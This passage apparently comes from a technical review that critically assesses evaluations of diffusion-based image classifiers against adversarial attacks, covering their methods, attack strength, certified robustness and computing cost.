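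2. Predict the noise once under each label.
3. Measure how far each prediction is from the noise that was really added.
4. Repeat this at many noise levels and average the errors for each label.
5. Choose the label with the smallest average error.

Write the average error for label y as

e_y(x) = E[ wₜ ‖ ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − ε ‖² ]

where the average runs over noise levels and noise draws, and wₜ is a weight for each level. Apart from a small constant, −e_y(x) is the ELBO on log p(x|y). If we use it in place of the log-likelihood and treat all classes as equally common, Bayes' rule gives

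p(y|x) ≈ exp( −e_y(x) ) / Σ_c exp( −e_c(x) )

If the average error is 6,400 with the label "frog", 6,405 with "airplane" and much higher with every other label, the classifier gives "frog" a probability of 99.3%.

Chen and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that the ELBO equals the log-likelihood for every class. It is enough to assume that the ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by the same amount for every class, because the shortfall then cancels. An attacker benefits by making the shortfall larger for the correct class than for the others. Premise 4 rules this out.

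Running the network once per label and noise level is slow, so Chen and colleagues altered its last layer to predict the noise for all ten labels at once. The first version classified only 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, although it had almost the same denoising loss as the original network and generated equally good images. Its predictions for different labels were nearly identical. This agrees with Fetaya and colleagues' finding that a model can fit photographs well while learning little about their classes. Training the new network to copy the original's prediction for each label solved the problem.

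### An ideal model as a nearest-neighbour classifier

Chen and colleagues also worked out how the classifier would behave with an optimal diffusion model, one with the lowest possible loss on a fixed set of images. In the simplest case, each class contains a single image m_y. Given the label y, the best denoiser always returns m_y, whatever the noisy input looks like. The squared error of its noise prediction is then

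ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) · ‖ x − m_y ‖²

so the classifier picks the class whose image is nearest to x.

With many images per class, the denoiser returns an average of them that gives the most weight to those closest to xₜ. At low noise levels the nearest image dominates, while at high levels the average approaches the plain mean of the class. Low levels also get more weight in the total because the factor in front is 9 when ᾱₜ is 0.9 and only 0.11 when ᾱₜ is 0.1. The ideal diffusion classifier is therefore a kind of distance-weighted nearest-neighbour classifier.

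This ideal classifier had 100% accuracy under AutoAttack with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that accurate density estimation makes a classifier robust. But they define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss on the training and test sets together, so it has stored the test images and their correct labels. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74, and different photographs are usually much further apart than that. The altered image therefore stays closest to its own original, and the classifier returns the label stored with it. The experiment does not show that a model would be robust if it learned the distribution of photographs without seeing the test images.

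The trained model did much worse, with 35.94% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 76.95% under the ℓ2 attack. On attacked images, its denoising loss was far higher than the optimal model's. Chen and colleagues suggest that either its density estimates were wrong or the ELBO was too far below its log-likelihood. The first would violate premise 2 and the second would violate premise 4, but their measurements cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

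### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

To improve on this, Chen and colleagues added a step before classification, likelihood maximisation. It looks for a more probable image x̂ close to the input:

minimise E[ wₜ ‖ ε_θ(x̂ₜ, t) − ε ‖² ] subject to ‖ x̂ − x ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The network receives no label in this step because the correct one is unknown. The step consists of five gradient updates, each using one random noise level and one random draw of noise. The diffusion classifier then labels x̂ instead of x. In a test on 100 images, robust accuracy rose and then fell as the limit on the change grew. A small limit keeps the image close to the attacker's version, while a large one can let the step turn it into an image of another class.

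PixelDefend also replaced an image with a more probable one nearby. It lost most of its apparent robustness once attackers used BPDA, which ignores the cleaning step when computing gradients.

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for 512 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
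| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

The Robust Diffusion Classifier had the highest accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, although each figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points. It did slightly worse under ℓ2 attacks than a network trained against them. But it was the only method in the table that did well under both, which matters to a defender who does not know which attack to expect.

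On 128 images from CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 53.12%, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network and 7.81% for DiffPure. On 256 images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 58.40%, compared with 56.64% for the best adversarially trained network, a difference well within the sampling error.

Chen and colleagues also tested StAdv, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of altering pixel values independently. It reduced the accuracy of networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks to about 5% or less. The diffusion classifier alone kept 93.55%, exactly its accuracy on clean images, so StAdv apparently never succeeded against it. Because another attack cut this classifier's accuracy by more than half, StAdv may simply have been badly suited to it. The claim that diffusion classifiers beat other methods by more than 30 percentage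 points on average depends heavily on the StAdv results.

### Averaging over noise

The score-based classifier and the diffusion classifier both use diffusion models to estimate log p(x|y), but they compute the estimate differently, which may explain their different results. The score-based classifier follows a single deterministic path from the image to noise. Each step depends on the one before, so a small change to the image can grow. The diffusion classifier adds random noise to the original image at every noise level and averages the denoising errors. Averaging over noisy copies smooths the estimate, so a small change to the image should have less effect.

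The diffusion classifier's 35.94% fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues could attack it with AutoAttack without approximating any gradients, so the figure does not depend on how well an attack handles likelihood maximisation. But the two classifiers used separately trained networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring method. A cleaner test would apply both methods to the same network.

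Another experiment shows that averaging alone does not make the classifier robust. Chen and colleagues trained their ten-label network with the usual classification loss instead of the denoising loss. It still computed its scores by averaging errors over noise levels, and it labelled 82.48% of test images correctly, but its accuracy under attack was 0%. The network could no longer remove noise, and the images it generated looked like noise.

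Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to denoise forces a network to find robust features, but learning to classify does not. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the result is good evidence that some of the robustness comes from learning to model images. The result also shows that the attacks could defeat a classifier of this form, so random noise alone is less likely to have protected the diffusion classifier.

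### The contribution of likelihood maximisation

Most of the gap between 0% and 75.67% depends on doing likelihood maximisation first. Chen and colleagues tried two versions of this maximisation. Both aim to minimise the same average loss, but at each step one computes it over all noise levels and the other over a single level picked at random. The table shows accuracy at 8/255.

| Likelihood maximisation | Ordinary classifier | Diffusion classifier |
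|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 35.94% |
| All noise levels at every step | 2.34% | 73.24% |
| One random level at every step | 71.68% | 80.07% |

These figures are for the diffusion classifier with its original, slower network. The headline figure of 75.67% is for the ten-label network, which is about seven times as fast overall but less accurate under attack.

With an ordinary classifier, nearly all the robustness depends on picking the noise level at random. Chen and colleagues argue that the extra randomness smooths the classifier's response and so removes adversarial examples. They say they accounted for the randomness by averaging gradients over 100 draws. Even so, the rise from 2% to 72% when the defence is made more random is reason to suspect that the attack failed.

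The diffusion classifier's accuracy, by contrast, stays above 73% even with the less random version. The same attack almost completely defeated the ordinary classifier behind that version, so the attack was not generally too weak. This is the paper's best evidence that the diffusion classifier itself contributes to the robustness. Chen and colleagues explain this result by saying that the step moves an image to where the diffusion model assigns it high probability, which should help the diffusion model more than an ordinary network.

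That explanation also suggests a weakness in the test. Likelihood maximisation lowers the diffusion model's loss, and the classifier then compares that loss across labels. To plan an attack, one needs to know how a change to the input alters the result of each optimisation step. This requires second derivatives of the loss, which BPDA omits.

### How strong the attacks were

Second derivatives need so much memory that Chen and colleagues could compute exact gradients only when likelihood maximisation took a single step. With one step, accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA, a difference of two images out of 512. They concluded that BPDA was good enough to evaluate the full classifier. But the error in BPDA's gradient could grow over the full classifier's five steps, and they had no exact gradients to check this.

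They also tried to find altered images that likelihood maximisation would leave unchanged. The attack added the denoising loss to its objective with a weight of 0, 1 or 10, and it counted as successful if any of the three worked. Accuracy was 77.54%, higher than under the standard attack. With a weight of 0, the attack targets only the label, and trying two more weights should only make it stronger. Either the version they ran was weaker than the standard attack in some other way, or the difference of about ten images may be due to chance.

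Another attack altered images to make their class scores match those of a clean image from a different class, much like the attack that defeated Li and colleagues' deep Bayes classifier. Accuracy under this attack was 90.04%, about the same as on clean images.

Randomness in the gradients does not seem to be the problem. Chen and colleagues recomputed the gradients repeatedly, and they hardly changed. Accuracy on 64 images was 68.75% whether they used one draw or averaged five or ten. But these checks cannot detect an error that BPDA makes in the gradient every time.

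Wang, Fu and colleagues tested likelihood maximisation in front of an ordinary classifier in *DiffHammer*. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 69.57% under BPDA but 40.55% under PGD with gradients computed through the cleaning step. Chen and colleagues had reported 71.68% for the same kind of system at twice that budget. BPDA therefore badly overstated this system's robustness, which makes the 75.67% reported under BPDA for the Robust Diffusion Classifier less reliable. Wang and colleagues did not attack likelihood maximisation combined with a diffusion classifier, so they provide no corrected figure.

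They also point out that an attacker trying to log in to a system may need to succeed only once, and can submit the same picture repeatedly to a randomised defence. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89%. When Wang and colleagues required the correct label in all of several attempts, accuracy under the PGD attack fell from 40.55% to 20.90%. Accuracy without an attack also fell, from 87.77% to 74.61%. The Robust Diffusion Classifier also draws random noise for each prediction, so its accuracy would presumably fall under this stricter test too.

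AutoAttack can overstate the accuracy of a random defence. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces this to how AutoAttack chooses between the original image and the result of an attack. With a random defence, the less effective one can look more successful by chance. The paper instead tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one that the defence classifies correctly least often. This lowered the measured accuracy of diffusion purifiers by up to ten percentage points, to about the same level as under PGD with averaged gradients. The same problem may explain why Yagoda and colleagues measured higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under one of its component attacks. It probably matters less for the diffusion classifier, whose gradients vary much less than DiffPure's.

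Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, question Chen and colleagues' reason for replacing the ordinary classifier. They argue that an attack on a purifier mainly exploits the diffusion model, steering it towards images the classifier will mislabel. Their theorem shows little more than that the attacker's gradient passes through the diffusion model, but their experiments are more substantial. They corrected several errors in earlier gradient code and averaged up to 128 random draws. When an attacker could try repeatedly, the purifiers' accuracy in these tests fell below 17.19%. They also found that earlier code omitted second derivatives for purifiers that use gradients to guide the cleaning, which made those purifiers look more robust than they were.

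If the diffusion model is the weak component, replacing the ordinary classifier with another diffusion model does not remove the weakness. The diffusion classifier alone contains no ordinary classifier and still lost 58 percentage points under the ℓ∞ attack, which supports this view. Likelihood maximisation may still help, but 75.67% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and an attack with exact gradients through all five steps might lower it considerably. There is better evidence that the diffusion classifier alone is more robust than the score-based classifier, because AutoAttack could use exact gradients against the diffusion classifier.

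### A certificate from smoothness

Certificates establish robustness without relying on the strength of a test attack. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same group, proves a limit on how fast the diffusion classifier's probabilities can change.

The limit comes from averaging the network's output over Gaussian noise, which bounds how steeply the average can change with the input, even if the network's own output changes very steeply. For an output h between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, the average E[ h(x + σε) ] changes by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. With σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.1 therefore changes the average by at most 0.08.

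Applying this to every noise level gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole classifier. On CIFAR-10, the certified radius works out at about

R = 0.39 · (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ is the probability of the correct class and p₂ that of the next most likely one. If they are 70% and 20%, no change with an ℓ2 length below 0.195 can alter the label. The classifier in the theorem divides its scores by the number of values in the image. This does not change which label wins, but it makes the probabilities less extreme, so the difference is often much smaller than 1.

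Since the difference can never exceed 1, this method cannot certify a radius above 0.39, and the average radius was 0.156. An ℓ∞ attacker can exceed an ℓ2 distance of 0.156 by changing every value by just 0.8/255. The bound therefore guarantees some robustness for the diffusion classifier, but far less than the attacks suggested.

The theorem requires the network's outputs to stay in the range of valid pixel values, but it does not require the network to model images well. A useless denoiser that met this requirement would satisfy the same Lipschitz bound, because averaging over noise limits how fast the class probabilities can change. Its certified radius would be close to zero, though, because the radius also depends on how far the correct class's probability is above the others, and a useless denoiser could not separate them.

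### Larger radii from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify larger radii, but it requires a classifier that works on noisy copies of the input. The original diffusion classifier estimates log p(x|y) for clean images, so it is not suited to noisy ones. Chen and colleagues therefore derived an ELBO for images that already contain noise of a known strength, using only noise levels above that strength. Their most accurate version works as follows:

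1. Take a noisy copy of the input and denoise it once to get an estimate of the clean image.
2. Add more noise to the noisy copy, and denoise the result under each label.
3. Repeat this at many higher noise levels, and choose the label whose denoised images are closest to the estimate on average.

Smoothing then takes a majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies of each image. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, Chen and colleagues certified 82.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. At 0.5, this means that for 70.7% of the images the classifier's label is correct and, with high probability, no change up to that length can alter it.

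These figures do not confirm the 75.67% because they apply to a different classifier, which votes over noisy copies without likelihood maximisation, and cover much smaller changes. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than twice the largest of these three radii. A radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255, and a radius of 0.75 up to about 3.5/255.

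Certified and measured accuracy are more directly comparable at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where the smoothed classifier has 70.7% certified accuracy and the diffusion classifier alone had 76.95% accuracy under attack. The certificate for the smoothed classifier does not guarantee the accuracy of the diffusion classifier alone, but the similar figures make substantial ℓ2 robustness more plausible than the attacks alone would.

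### What earns the certificate

Any classifier can get a certificate from smoothing, so generative modelling is not necessary for one. But the radius depends on how consistently the classifier recognises noisy copies, and a diffusion model may help with that. Chen and colleagues compare their method with other smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10:

| Smoothed classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
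|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on noisy images | 61.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, then ordinary classifier (Carlini) | 73.8% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, then ordinary classifier (DensePure) | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, then diffusion classifier | 68.8% | 41.2% | 25.6% |
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

Smoothing gives an ordinary network a substantial certificate. Adding a diffusion model to remove the noise improves the certificate further, even though an ordinary classifier still chooses the label. But with the same kind of denoiser, a diffusion classifier did worse than an ordinary classifier at all three radii. The diffusion classifier did better only when it scored the noisy image directly. On this evidence, generative modelling helps to enlarge the certificate, but choosing the label by Bayes'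 rule does not automatically help.

The comparison is uneven because the two methods with an ordinary classifier after the denoiser used additional training images, while Chen and colleagues' method did not. Its vote also used a tenth as many noisy copies, which makes its certified radii smaller. At a radius of 0.75, a smoothed ensemble of ordinary networks reached 52.4% without extra data, which is within the sampling error of the diffusion classifier's 54.5%.

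The advantage is clearer on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Chen and colleagues certified 46.3% of the images at a radius of 0.25, compared with 37.5% for the best other method, and 32.8% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 18.6%. This comparison is better evidence that a diffusion classifier improves the results of smoothing, because none of the methods used extra data.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes about 100 million passes through the network, given 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels. (The paper gives a billion, which doesn't match its reported sample size.) Kassis and colleagues exclude such certified defences from their evaluation partly because of this heavy computation, and partly because an attacker can exceed the certified radius with a change that is still imperceptible.

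### Text-to-image classifiers and computing cost

A text-to-image model can also serve as a diffusion classifier. The network receives a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" instead of a class label, and the classifier chooses the prompt that gives the smallest denoising error. It is zero-shot, meaning that it needs no further training for the classes in question. Chen and colleagues note that early work on such classifiers did not examine adversarial attacks. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that generative classifiers perform better on other kinds of unusual data, but this does not show whether they withstand adversarial attacks.

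*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) attacks a classifier built from Stable Diffusion and reports strong robustness on CIFAR-10, even before additional training. Its method, Truth Maximization, trains the model further with the correct labels, and the paper claims state-of-the-art results against AutoAttack and other white-box attacks.

Stable Diffusion, however, gives an attacker another target, the encoder. The model works on the latent code of an image, so the classifier receives the image only through the encoder. If a small change gave a picture of a cat the same code as a picture of a dog, every prompt would produce the same error for both pictures, no matter how well the diffusion model had learned cats and dogs. The latent attacks on autoencoders aim for this kind of match, although they often needed large changes on simpler models. A convincing test of a text-to-image classifier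 should include such an attack.

Classifiers built from diffusion models are difficult to test thoroughly because they require so much computation, and an attack repeats that computation many times for every image and also has to compute gradients. On one graphics card, Chen and colleagues needed 9.76 seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 image with the diffusion classifier, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. The ten-label network reduced the time for the full Robust Diffusion Classifier to 1.43 seconds.

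In the follow-up paper, Chen and colleagues found two further ways to save time. Denoising the same noisy images under every label makes the comparison between labels less random, and about eight noise levels were then enough to preserve accuracy. For ImageNet, a quick first pass discards most of the 1,000 classes, and the classifier compares only the rest in detail. They report that these methods cut computation by a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet without reducing certified robustness. But experiments in the earlier paper showed that using fewer noise levels could greatly reduce accuracy under attack while barely affecting clean accuracy, so a faster version needs its own robustness test.

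Mei, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, also argue that diffusion-based defences are hard to evaluate fully under strong attacks because they require so much computation. They instead assign each class a fixed random pattern and train a small diffusion model to turn an image into the pattern for its class. The predicted label is the class whose pattern is nearest to the model's output. One prediction takes about 27 billion arithmetic operations, compared with about 14 trillion for DiffPure, which makes it practical to test the whole dataset.

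Mei and colleagues report better robustness than both adversarial training and earlier diffusion-based methods. But their diffusion model learns to produce a label pattern from an image rather than to model the images in each class. This makes it closer to a discriminative classifier, so its results are not evidence that modelling p(x|y) makes a classifier robust.
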